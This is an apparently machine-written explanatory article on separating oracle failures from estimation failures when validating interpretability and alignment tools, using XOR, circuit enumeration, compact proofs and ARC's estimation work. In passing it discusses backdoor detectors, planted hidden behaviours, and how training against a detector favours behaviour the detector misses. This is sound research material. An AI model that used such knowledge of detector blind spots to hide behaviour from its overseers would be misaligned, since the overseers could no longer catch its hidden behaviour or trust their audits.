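# Separating oracle failures from estimation failures when validating alignment tools

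## What an oracle failure and an estimation failure are

An alignment tool is a method for showing what an AI model computes, knows or tends to do. Researchers need such tools because people can learn almost nothing from reading a neural network's parameters, often billions of numbers, and the model's account of itself may be wrong. To validate a tool, researchers run it on cases where they already know the correct answer, called the *ground truth*, either because someone built it into the case or because the case is small enough to compute the answer exactly.

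When the tool gets one of these cases wrong, the validator must decide whether to collect more data or change the method. An *estimation failure* is a wrong answer that disappears when exact quantities replace estimates. The tool's logic is sound, but its inputs were too noisy or too few, so better inputs will fix the problem. An *oracle failure* is a wrong answer that remains when all the method's inputs are exact. The logic is wrong, so more data will only make the tool produce the same wrong answer more reliably. The name comes from an imagined oracle that supplies every quantity the method uses without error, as if data and computation were unlimited. A test under those conditions is an *oracle test*.

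### The tools

A circuit finder looks for a *circuit*, the components and connections in a network that carry out a particular behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) define a circuit as a subgraph with at least one path from input to output, and judge it by how closely its outputs match those of the whole network.

Many circuit finders are based on *activation patching*, which replaces one component's value with its value from another input and measures how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the method. The experimenter chooses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in", then runs the model on the first and saves its internal values. Next, the experimenter runs the model on the second prompt, but overwrites one component's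 value with the saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. The experimenter repeats this for every component of interest.

Other methods start from a guess at the algorithm a network uses. For example, the guess might be that the network adds three numbers by summing the first two and then adding the third. To test this, researchers give 1, 2, 3 to both the algorithm and the network. They replace the algorithm's intermediate sum with the one it computes for 4, 5, 6, so that it returns 9 + 3 = 12. They then make the matching swap in the network, copying in the activations from its run on 4, 5, 6 that supposedly hold the intermediate sum, and check whether it also returns 12. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the proportion of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *MIB* (2025),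 a benchmark for interpretability methods, counts each match as one piece of evidence for the guess.

A feature extractor breaks activations down into features, which are patterns that ideally each represent one concept. A common type, the sparse autoencoder, is a small network that learns to rebuild the activations from a few active units at a time.

A *backdoor* is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. Backdoor detectors are meant to distinguish models that have a backdoor from models that don't, while auditing tools are meant to uncover any hidden behaviour. Researchers can get ground truth for all of these tools by making a *planted model*, which is a model they have given a known circuit, feature set, backdoor or behaviour.

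### Splitting the error

Call the quantity or structure that a method should recover its *target* (statisticians say estimand), and write $t$ for the true value. Write $P$ for the whole population of inputs and $P_n$ for a sample of $n$ of them. $T(P)$ is the method's output when every quantity in it is exact. Exact quantities often cost too much, so a cheaper formula stands in for them; its output is $A(P)$ on the whole population and $A(P_n)$ on the sample. The validator sees only $A(P_n)$, whose error splits as follows:

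$$A(P_n) - t = [A(P_n) - A(P)] + [A(P) - T(P)] + [T(P) - t]$$

The algebra is trivial because the middle terms cancel, but the decomposition is useful because each bracket has its own remedy. The first bracket is *sampling error*, which comes from using a finite sample in place of the population and normally shrinks with more data. The second is *approximation error*, which comes from using a formula that needs less computation, and more data does not remove it. The third is *oracle error*, which only a change of method or question can reduce.

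Circuit finding provides a clear example of the second bracket. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) state in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that computing exact patching effects takes two runs of the network per connection per input. Edge attribution patching avoids most of those runs by using a first-order Taylor approximation, which multiplies the gradient of the output by the difference between the two activation values. If a component's value is 0 on one prompt and 1 on the other, and the model's output is the square of that value, patching the component changes the output by 1. But the gradient at 0 is 0, so the approximation gives an effect of 0, no matter how many such pairs of prompts are used.

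Oracle error has more varied causes. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe one as a gap between the quantity a claim is about and the quantity the evidence identifies. For example, a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations, may show that a concept is readable from some layer, while the claim is that the model computes with it. Even a perfect measurement of readability would not establish that claim. They annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supported, though they attribute this partly to the field's loose vocabulary.

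The nearest published taxonomy, in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), lists four failure modes. The first is estimation error, which there includes variation across random seeds and settings. The others are misspecification (even the best explanation the method can express fits poorly), non-identifiability (several incompatible explanations fit equally well) and a mismatch between what someone measured and what they claimed. These three can persist even with perfect information, so they show up together in an oracle test. Non-identifiability is the hardest to repair. A target is *identifiable* if perfect information narrows it to a single answer. Otherwise, any method using the same information can only guess among the candidates.

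Some wrong marks in a validation fall outside the three brackets, and a validator has to rule them out before blaming either logic or data:

- In a *search failure*, the method's own criterion ranks the right answer best, but the search or optimiser does not find it. Because the validator has the ground truth, there is a direct check: score the planted answer with the method's criterion. If it beats the answer that the tool returned, the search is at fault.
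- In a *label error*, the planted ground truth is not a correct description of what the test model does, or not the only one. Méloux and colleagues found many perfect circuits in a single small network, and a finder that returned an unlisted one would lose marks it deserved.
- In a *use failure*, the tool's output contains the evidence, but the person or agent using it does not reach the right conclusion. *AuditBench* (2026), a set of 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviours, offers a likely example: tools that did well on their own failed to improve the results of an AI agent that had them to hand.

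If the output is a set of connections, subtraction has no literal meaning, so one measures distances instead. The sum of the three distances is then an upper limit on the total error and need not equal it. The bracketed terms in the formula can also have opposite signs, so a sampling error may cancel an oracle error and a broken method may get the right answer.

### A worked example: AND and XOR

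A tool has to decide whether the first of a function's two binary inputs matters. Each input is an independent fair coin flip. The tool's rule is to call the first input relevant if the function's mean output when that input is 1 differs by more than 0.25 from its mean output when that input is 0. The first input matters in both functions below, so the correct answer is "relevant".

AND outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. When the first input is 0, the output is always 0. When the first input is 1, the output equals the second input, which averages 0.5. The exact difference between the two averages is 0.5, so the rule passes the oracle test. With four samples for each value of the first input, one group is all zeros, and each output in the other is like a fair coin flip. The rule needs at least two ones in that group, which happens in 11 of the 16 possible sequences, so it succeeds 69%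 of the time. The other 31% are estimation failures. With 100 samples per value, the chance of failure is below one in a million.

XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. The output equals the second input when the first is 0, and the opposite of the second input when the first is 1. The output averages 0.5 in both cases, so the exact difference is 0 and the rule fails the oracle test. But with four samples for each value of the first input, the number of ones in each group varies by chance, and the rule fires whenever the two counts differ by at least two. This happens in 74 of 256 equally likely outcomes, or 29% of the time. With 100 samples per value, the rule fires about 3 times in 10,000.

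| Samples per value | Rule succeeds on AND | Rule succeeds on XOR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 69% | 29% |
| 16 | 96% | 11% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 0.03% |
| Exact quantities | always | never |

A validator with one sample per value cannot distinguish the sound case from the hopeless one. With four samples per value, the validator might reasonably mistake the XOR score for that of a weak method that needs more data, but more data makes the score worse. If "relevant" counts as 1 and "not relevant" as 0 in the formula, the oracle error on XOR is always −1. In the 74 lucky outcomes, the sampling error is +1, which cancels the oracle error.

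Those lucky successes carry no information about relevance. If the output were a copy of the second input, the first would have no influence, but the two groups would still be independent coin flips and the rule would call the first input relevant in the same 74 outcomes out of 256. A validation that used only relevant inputs would count these lucky calls as successes. Adding one control with an irrelevant input would expose the problem. Running the tool at several sample sizes also exposes it, because a success rate that falls as data accumulates points strongly to an oracle failure.

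The exact calculation also shows what to repair. The difference on XOR is exactly zero, so lowering the threshold would not help. (It would help on an AND of four inputs, where the exact difference is 0.125 and the rule fails only because the threshold of 0.25 is too strict.) The rule fails on XOR because it does not use the second input. When that input is held fixed, flipping the first always changes the XOR output. A rule that compares outputs this way gets both two-input functions right from four observations, one for each row of the truth table.

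Activation patching can similarly miss components, but with AND gates. Heimersheim and Nanda consider a component C that switches on only when A and B are both on. Denoising, one way to patch, starts from a corrupted run and restores one component at a time to its value from a clean run. Restoring only A or only B changes nothing because the other is still corrupted. Only restoring C has an effect, so denoising misses two of the circuit's three components. Patching in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, finds all three. For an OR gate, denoising finds all three and the other direction finds only C. The result therefore depends on the direction of patching, which is left out when patching is described, as it usually is, as showing which components matter. Sampling plays no part in this error, since exact measurements on every possible prompt would still give the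 wrong circuit if the direction were wrong.

### Where the distinction comes from

Economists made this distinction in the 1940s. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, asked what one could learn about supply and demand from prices and quantities alone. He assumed that the full probability distribution of the observations was known, so as to separate the problems of finite samples from those that persist with infinite data. Even then, the demand curve could not be recovered, because a mixture of the true demand and supply equations in fixed proportions also fits every observation and can be mistaken for the demand equation. The demand curve becomes recoverable if the model includes rainfall that shifts supply but not demand.

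Koopmans's case needs a different repair from the XOR case. The joint distribution of inputs and output determines the answer to the XOR question, but the rule uses only part of that distribution, so a better rule is enough. In Koopmans's case, no rule can recover the answer from prices and quantities alone, so one needs a new kind of evidence or a further assumption.

Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, gave a checkable condition for identification. Under mild assumptions, a parameter vector is locally identifiable exactly when its information matrix is nonsingular. That matrix measures how strongly small changes in the parameters alter the distribution of the data. If it is singular, the parameters can shift in some direction with no first-order effect on that distribution. Dufour and Hsiao (2006) note that identification is necessary for consistent estimation but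 not sufficient, because in some pathological models the parameters are identified and consistent estimation still fails.

Causal discovery, which means inferring from data which variables cause which, made the two-stage analysis routine. Its standard method, the PC algorithm, starts with a graph that links every pair of variables. It deletes a link whenever the two variables are independent, first on their own and then given larger and larger sets of neighbours. In *Estimating High-Dimensional Directed Acyclic Graphs with the PC-Algorithm*, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2007) first assume perfect knowledge of every independence and show that the algorithm recovers the correct set of links, provided that the data are "faithful", meaning the independences in the data are exactly those that the causal graph implies. They then replace that knowledge with statistical tests on samples and prove that,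 for sparse graphs and Gaussian data, the probability of error goes to zero as the sample grows, even with far more variables than observations.

XOR breaks the faithfulness condition. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) points out that if two fair coins jointly cause a third variable through XOR, any two of the three variables are independent, even in the whole population. The PC algorithm would therefore delete all three links in its first round and return an empty graph, despite having perfect information.

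Colombo and Maathuis (2012), in *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning*, call the two stages the "oracle version" and the "sample version", and use the contrast as a diagnostic. With perfect information, the order in which the variables are listed doesn't affect the PC algorithm's output. But when the algorithm was run on real measurements of 5,361 yeast genes in 63 organisms, using 25 random orderings, it returned about 5,000 links each time, about 2,000 of which appeared in no more than half of the orderings. Order can affect the output only through mistakes in the tests, so this instability is an estimation failure.

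Circuit finders rarely allow such a clear inference. Méloux and colleagues found that the circuits these methods return change substantially when the input data change slightly, but they warn that this instability is consistent with non-identifiability and does not prove it. Sampling noise and approximation error can also cause instability, and distinguishing them from non-identifiability requires a test that removes both.

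"Oracle failure" is not a settled term in alignment research, where people describe the same problem as misspecification, non-identifiability or a mismatched estimand. In the same field, "oracle" can also mean a hypothetical AI that only answers questions. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for language models trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. Like other alignment tools, these models can have either kind of failure.

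### Why run the exact tests first

Exact tests on small cases need little computation. The XOR calculation takes a few minutes by hand, and a laptop can work through every input to a network with a handful of neurons. The computation grows steeply with size, and Méloux and colleagues had enough compute for exact patching scores only on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards. An exact result on a small case is also decisive about the method's logic, because noise can't explain it. A failure there is usually easy to explain, as the zero difference on XOR was, whereas a poor score on a large model could come from any of the causes above.

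The main objection is that small cases may not resemble real models. A method could fail on XOR but do well in practice because trained networks seldom contain anything like it. Researchers in causal discovery have the same doubt about their own counterexamples. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (2026) constructs a four-variable example, related to XOR, that violates even a relaxed form of the faithfulness assumption, but concedes that such relationships may well be uncommon in nature.

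The strength of the objection depends on the structure. It is weak for AND and OR gates, since Heimersheim and Nanda point to real counterparts in transformers, the networks behind current language models. One attention head may depend on an earlier one, which gives an AND, and backup heads that take over when another is disrupted give an OR. The objection is stronger for pure XOR, so a validator who finds a failure on XOR should look for evidence that the structure occurs in the models of interest before discarding the tool.

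Passing a small case is weaker evidence than failing one. One counterexample refutes the claim that a method's logic is sound in general, but a method can get every two-input function right and still fail on a large model, which may contain structures that no small case includes. Computing $T(P)$ to check the method's answer is usually impractical at that scale.

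## Testing with exact quantities on cases small enough to enumerate

Most alignment tools combine a criterion for a good answer with a search for an answer that meets it. A circuit finder, for example, may look for the smallest part of a network that gives the same outputs as the whole. In a very small network, a computer can skip the search and score every possible answer on every possible input. The scores are then exact, so any failure comes from the criterion.

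### The procedure

The test has four steps:

1. Write down the target and decide when two answers count as the same.
2. Choose a case with few enough inputs and candidate answers to list them all.
3. Compute every candidate's score exactly.
4. Count the candidates that the criterion accepts.

If the criterion accepts no answers, nothing the method can express fits the network. If it accepts exactly one, the validator compares that answer with the ground truth, and a mismatch is an oracle failure. If it accepts more than one, it does not identify the target, and a tool that relies on it can only choose arbitrarily among the accepted answers. Running the tool's usual search on the same case also exposes any search failure.

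The lists grow quickly. A task with $n$ binary inputs has $2^n$ possible inputs, and IIA needs a pair of inputs for every swap, which makes $4^n$ pairs. The candidates usually run out of hand first. If any subset of a network's connections can be a circuit, each extra connection doubles the list. For a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of equal width and one output, the numbers are:

| Neurons per hidden layer | Connections | Subsets of connections | Time at a million per second |
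|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 0.001 seconds |
| 3 | 18 | 262,144 | 0.3 seconds |
| 4 | 28 | 268 million | 4.5 minutes |
| 5 | 40 | 1.1 trillion | 13 days |

### How many explanations fit one small network

Méloux and colleagues ran this procedure on networks of exactly this shape, which they had trained to compute two-input logic gates such as XOR. A full explanation of such a network says which part does the work and what that part computes. Some researchers find the circuit first and then interpret it, while others start from an algorithm and look for it in the network. Each route takes two searches:

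- **Circuits.** They listed the subnetworks, deleted everything outside each one and ran what remained on XOR data. A subnetwork that made no mistakes was a "perfect" circuit.
- **Interpretations.** For each perfect circuit, they worked forward from the inputs, one neuron at a time. They looked for every cut-off that splits a neuron's activations into a 0 group and a 1 group, and labelled the neuron with the logic gate that the split produces. If several cut-offs worked, they followed up each one.
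- **Algorithms.** They listed the formulas for XOR that use AND, OR and NOT up to a depth of three, and found 56.
- **Mappings.** For a given formula, they assigned its intermediate steps to sets of neurons in every possible way and measured the IIA. A mapping with an IIA of 1 was perfect, and they counted only those that no larger mapping contained.

In one XOR network with three neurons per hidden layer, they found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. When they started from candidate algorithms instead, they tried only two, and both had perfect mappings, 159 in total. In a second network of the same size, they found 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations, and 4 of the 56 formulas had valid mappings.

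They list all 24 interpretations of one circuit from the second network, which shows where such large numbers come from. One first-layer neuron has its highest activation when both inputs are 0, an intermediate one when a single input is 1, and its lowest when both are 1. With a cut-off of 0.321 the neuron computes NOR, and with a cut-off of −0.003 it computes NAND. Both readings are correct, but each discards some of the information in the neuron's activation. The ambiguity arises partly because the candidate list contains only two-valued gates. A label such as "how many inputs are 1" would cover both readings.

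Other differences are trivial. The first two interpretations on the list disagree only about the gate at the output neuron, and those two gates give different results only when both neurons feeding it are 0, which no input produces. Two of the four formulas that map onto the network are rewrites of each other by De Morgan's laws, and they map onto the same neurons with 0 and 1 swapped. A validator could fairly count each of these pairs as one answer, which is why the first step of the procedure matters so much. Merging each pair would reduce the totals but would not make the answer unique, because two different neurons in that network can each serve as the OR step.

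When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 on the circuit-first route and from 8 to 3,700 on the algorithm-first route. These medians exclude networks where they found no explanations. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping. The circuit counts are lower bounds because they tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

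Training on several tasks at once had the opposite effect. They trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer on one to six gates in parallel, expecting that networks with more tasks would have less spare capacity. The number of explanations fell significantly up to four gates and didn't change significantly beyond that. This gives some reason to hope that large models, which perform a huge number of tasks with the same neurons, are less ambiguous than their size suggests.

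They also tested a less artificial case, a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. Its hidden layers have 128, 128, 3, 3 and 3 neurons, which is too many connections to enumerate every circuit, so they enumerated only the circuits in the last few layers and found 3,209 valid ones. Any valid circuit in the first part of the network can continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuits or at least 3,209.

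### Why this is an oracle result

XOR has four possible inputs, so a test on all four covers the whole population and leaves no sampling error. Méloux and colleagues ran every candidate circuit directly instead of using a faster formula, so there is no approximation error either. In the notation of the previous section, they computed $T(P)$, a set of 85 circuits. The circuit counts may still contain some sampling error, because the inputs could carry random noise and a noisy validation set is a sample. More noise samples might have eliminated some of the circuits.

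Suppose a validator marked one of the 85 circuits as correct and gave the case to a finder with a flawless search. If the finder chose among the circuits at random, it would pick the marked one about 1% of the time, and more data would not raise that score. The criterion has an oracle failure if the target is the circuit that the network uses, but not if the target is any circuit sufficient to compute XOR.

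### Trying to break the tie

The 2026 post series *Which Circuit Is It?* repeats the enumeration on a small XOR network and then applies stricter tests to the circuits that remain. Circuits 34 and 44 performed best. Their outputs matched the full network's about equally well, even with noisy inputs and inputs far outside the normal range.

The third post, *Poking and Editing the Circuits*, compares the candidate circuits by intervention. Changing a node inside the circuit should affect the circuit and the full network in the same way, while changing a node outside it should have little effect on the network's answer. With ordinary activation values, circuit 34 tracked the network slightly better than 44 when the changes were inside the circuit, and both passed when the changes were outside. With extreme values, most candidates passed when the changes were inside the circuit, probably because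 the neurons' activation function flattens out at extremes, but every candidate failed when the changes were outside. Circuit 34 won on the average of the four tests, but the post describes the gap as too small to settle the matter.

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, the fourth post, swaps the whole circuit, or everything outside it, between two runs with different inputs. Several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency (the circuit alone restores the answer) and necessity (corrupting the circuit destroys it). Only circuit 34 also had the top score for both completeness (high if the rest of the network cannot restore the answer by itself) and independence (high if corrupting the rest does no harm). But circuit 34 is a set of nodes, and different sets of connections among those nodes all had the same scores.

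These tests narrow the list, so some of the ambiguity comes from weak criteria. The result for circuit 34 has two limitations. First, the complete network would have perfect completeness and independence because nothing lies outside it, so both measures favour larger circuits unless something penalises size. Second, nobody built a known mechanism into this network. We know which function it computes but have no independent record of how, so we can't check that circuit 34 is the right one. Transformers compiled from known programs come with such a record, and some are small enough to enumerate.

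### Does one failure break a technique?

The series starts from the strict premise that a technique is already broken if it fails even once in so easy a setting. Whether one failure is enough depends on what people claim the technique does. One counterexample refutes a guarantee, such as "any circuit that matches the network's outputs is the one the network uses", but not a claim about averages, such as "this method usually finds the components that matter".

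The rule that failed on XOR in the previous section can be checked on every function of two binary inputs, because there are only 16. With exact quantities, the rule is right about 14 of them and wrong about XOR and its negation. It therefore can't serve as a guarantee, but as a rule of thumb it is right 87.5% of the time if all 16 functions are equally common in the models of interest.

Averages are less reassuring if something selects for failures. For example, if developers train a model against a detector, training will favour whatever behaviour the detector misses, even if that behaviour was rare before. A tool used this way needs something closer to a guarantee, so the strict premise is about right in that case. Méloux and colleagues take a middle position. They accept that their problem may not arise in large language models, but say that anyone who believes this should show why it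 would disappear.

### Does the answer have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues also discuss whether it matters that explanations are not unique. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it helps people predict and control the model, even if another would do as well. Similarly, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Choosing the simplest explanation did not yield a single answer in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different account. They see more promise in criteria that require an explanation to account for every part of the network, including the parts it leaves out.

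A validator can also define the target as a class of equivalent answers and accept any member of it. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measures how often circuit-based claims change when analysts make different but defensible choices. It acknowledges that the strongest objection to its design is that, if all the circuits behave identically, a changed claim may reflect only which circuit the search returned.

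However, the class can't be too broad. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proves that if two interpretations count as equivalent whenever they match at some level of detail, equivalence reduces to having the same outputs. Every network that computes XOR would then have the same interpretation, which would make the term meaningless. To avoid this, the paper fixes the level of detail in advance and accepts some non-identifiability as a result.

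The right class of circuits depends on how the answer will be used. Any of the 85 circuits is enough to predict outputs on the four XOR inputs. Predicting outputs on unfamiliar inputs requires a narrower class, because circuits that agree on those four inputs can disagree on others. Removing a behaviour is more demanding still, because if two circuits with no parts in common can each produce it, deleting one may leave the behaviour unchanged.

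### Enumerating part of a language model

No one can list every circuit in a language model, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that the same task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. But every subset of a small group of neurons can be enumerated. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) does this for groups of 12 neurons, with $2^{12}$ = 4,096 subsets per group.

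The main experiment used questions with an intermediate step. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz ran the model on this question while overwriting 12 neurons with their values from the simpler question of who the main character is. In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer (Simba) in 28 of 32 cases, while overwriting 12 random neurons never did.

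Changing the answer rarely required the full group of neurons. On the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had 4, 7 or 8 neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only weakly preferred the right answer, and in 4 of the 13 where the preference was stronger. However, Yavuz chose the dividing line between weaker and stronger preferences after seeing some of the data.

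These counts are exhaustive only within each group. Yavuz chose the 12 neurons partly with a gradient approximation, which may have missed neurons that matter only in combination. He identified the disjoint subsets from the model's output scores, without checking the text the model would generate. Each result also applies to only one prompt.

A second experiment produced a clear oracle failure. Yavuz took a model that was choosing between two possible capitals and set 12 selected neurons to zero. The model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. The effects of the 12 neurons added up almost perfectly and carried over to rephrased and new questions. But replacing their values with those from other capital questions changed nothing, because the values hardly vary from question to question. The model depends on a roughly constant signal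 from these neurons, and setting them to zero removes it. Zeroing is the wrong intervention for finding out what information a neuron carries, so even with all 4,096 measurements available, the results would have supported the wrong conclusion that these neurons hold the answer.

### Brute force and shorter proofs

Enumerating inputs can also take a lot of compute, even when the candidate explanation is already known. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to avoid enumeration in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are $64^4$ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. Running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but they had enough compute to do this only for sequences of up to four numbers.

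They then asked whether understanding a model could lead to a proof that needs less computation. They examined the weights and found that the transformers attend much more to larger numbers (about 3.4 times as much for each step up), copy whatever they attend to, and are hardly affected by position. One proof uses part of this structure to check only sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The mathematics of attention guarantees that if the model is right on all the simple sequences related to one with more distinct numbers, it is right on that one too. If the model fails any of them, the proof counts the original sequence as an error, so the result is a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

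| Proof | Floating-point operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check simple sequences ("cubic") | $2^{25}$ | 95.31% |
| Use more of the interpretation ("sub-cubic") | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Same, without one refinement | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times less computation than brute force and loses less than five percentage points. Shorter proofs lose much more. The refinement missing from the last row deals with a sum of two terms that share a variable. Taking the worst case of each term separately may give that variable two different values at once, which is impossible. Moving the average of one term into the other avoids most of the resulting loss.

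Proofs like these are useful for validation because they are worst-case arguments, so a false explanation can't produce a guarantee that is too high. But when a guarantee is low, the explanation may be wrong, or it may be right while the proof deals crudely with whatever the explanation leaves out. The second problem is a form of approximation error, and Gross and colleagues ran into it repeatedly. One of the key matrices in their transformers is almost entirely a single pattern, about 620 times stronger than the next, so a simple approximation of it works well. But the matrix is a product of four others, and when they approximated each of the four and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, the guarantee became trivial. The real errors mostly cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why.

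They did find that, among proofs of similar length, models that fitted the explanation more closely tended to have stronger guarantees, though the correlation was moderate (an $R^2$ of 0.41 for the clearest type of proof). *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a general way to grade explanations for both accuracy and simplicity. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) sketches how one could, in principle, build such a proof from a crosscoder, a feature extractor that covers several layers at once. In such a proof, part of the error comes from several features acting on the same neuron.

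### Where exact analysis runs out

Real-number inputs cannot all be listed, but it may be possible to list the different ways a network processes them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, has used this to find out how large a network it can fully explain. ARC's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. For ARC, an explanation must yield a *mechanistic estimate*, which is a figure for the network's accuracy deduced from its weights without running it on sample inputs. The estimate should be at least as accurate as one from random sampling that uses the same amount of computation.

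The networks that ARC has studied longest read a sequence of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest. The smallest has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. Its answer depends on the difference between two output scores. If the two inputs are plotted as a point on a plane, the plane divides into a few wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge, the difference is $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, with both coefficients positive. In most wedges the coefficients ensure the right answer. In the other two, the coefficients should be equal but differ by about 1 part in 2,048, so the network's dividing line is slightly tilted from the correct one. The sliver between the two lines takes up about $1/(2\pi \times 2{,}048)$ of the plane, or 1 part in 13,000. Normally distributed inputs are equally likely to lie in every direction, so this fraction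 is also the error rate, and it is very close to what ARC measured. Sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to reach the same precision.

ARC also tests whether an explanation is complete by adding up how surprising its facts are, in bits, and comparing the total with the amount of optimisation that went into selecting the network. In the 10-parameter explanation, the signs and sizes of the weights account for 14 bits, the comparisons in the easy wedges for 4, and the near-equality in the hard ones for 22. The total of 40 bits is plausibly about equal to the optimisation from training, so ARC considers the network fully understood.

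This method amounts to checking every wedge, and the number of wedges grows exponentially with depth. The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. ARC had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. The resulting estimate roughly matches the one from sampling, and ARC believes, with some doubt, that it more or less understands the network.

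The third network has 432 parameters, takes ten numbers as input and is 95.3% accurate. Brute force is infeasible here, so ARC looked for recognisable features. It worked out that five of the 16 neurons track the largest number so far, in some cases leaving out one position. If the maximum drops when a position is left out, that position held the largest number. ARC also used this idea to build a network by hand, with 22 neurons and 99% accuracy. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have denser connections, and ARC could not match them to anything in the handmade version. It also had not accounted for the errors in its approximations. In January 2026, ARC had no mechanistic estimate for this network that could compete with sampling, and it posed finding one as an open challenge.

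Testing 10,000 random sequences would measure the accuracy to within a fraction of a percentage point, but deriving it is hard. At least for networks of this kind, then, a validator can no longer use full explanation as ground truth beyond a size somewhere between 32 and 432 parameters. Less ambitious exact tests work on larger networks, as the exact patching scores for GPT-2 small show.

ARC has since had more success with a different kind of network. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of networks with random weights. Their method calculates how each layer changes a summary of the input distribution (means, covariances and higher-order statistics), instead of running sampled inputs through the network. They prove that for sufficiently wide networks with polynomial activation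 functions, the method can reach a given small error with less computation than sampling, by a factor proportional to the width. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons and a standard activation function, it was sometimes more than 100 times as efficient as sampling.

The advantage is greatest for rare events, which matter for alignment because a dangerous behaviour may appear in only one input in a billion. Sampling gives almost no information about an event too rare to appear in the sample. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the new method sometimes came within 30% of the true probability for events 100 times rarer than sampling could detect with similar computation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example of why structure helps. Suppose an output occurs only when three independent conditions all hold, about once in $10^{18}$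 inputs. Estimating that probability directly would take roughly $10^{18}$ samples, but estimating the probability of each condition separately and multiplying the results takes about three million.

In June 2026 ARC announced a contest to improve on these methods, with at least $100,000 in prizes. A contestant who blogs as jamesrahenry reported that plain sampling was still the best approach in the first phase. The contest uses random weights and the proof averages over them, so neither covers trained networks, including the 432-parameter one.

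## Checking for failures that no amount of data removes

Enumeration is infeasible for most networks that people use, but two other checks for oracle failures work at any size and don't need a planted answer. One is to prove that the method's criterion accepts wrong answers. The other is to run the method on a network that has nothing to find, such as one with random weights, and see whether it still finds something.

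Each proof uses two cases that differ in the target but give the method exactly the same result. More data can't help, because even perfect data would only reveal that shared result. Koopmans's argument about supply and demand had this form. Such a proof rests on assumptions about the models or the method, and those assumptions are where to look for a repair.

### Attribution scores

A feature attribution method scores each input feature by its contribution to a model's output. People use the scores to answer questions such as whether a higher credit score would improve an applicant's chance of a loan, or whether a model that diagnoses X-rays relies on a watermark. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods with two properties:

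- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the model's output on this input minus its average output over a set of baseline inputs.
- *Linearity*: if the model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most widely used methods, have both properties. SHAP averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's gradient along a path from a baseline input to the real one.

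A model with a single feature shows how completeness causes trouble. Suppose the baseline values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the user wants to know how the model behaves near 0. Completeness requires the score to be $f(0)$ minus the average output. The models $f(x) = x$, $f(x) = -x$ and $f(x) = 0$ all get a score of 0 − 0 = 0, even though increasing the feature raises the first model's output, lowers the second's and doesn't change the third's.

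The proof generalises this example. A model can combine any behaviour near the input with any score. Since the baseline includes values further away, one can change the model's output at those values until its average output gives the chosen score, without changing its behaviour near the input. Linearity extends the argument to many features. If the output depends on only one of them, the others score 0 and that one accounts for the whole difference. A rising model and a falling model can therefore have the same score, and no rule that uses only the score can distinguish them. In the worst case, the rule's sensitivity and specificity add up to no more than 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

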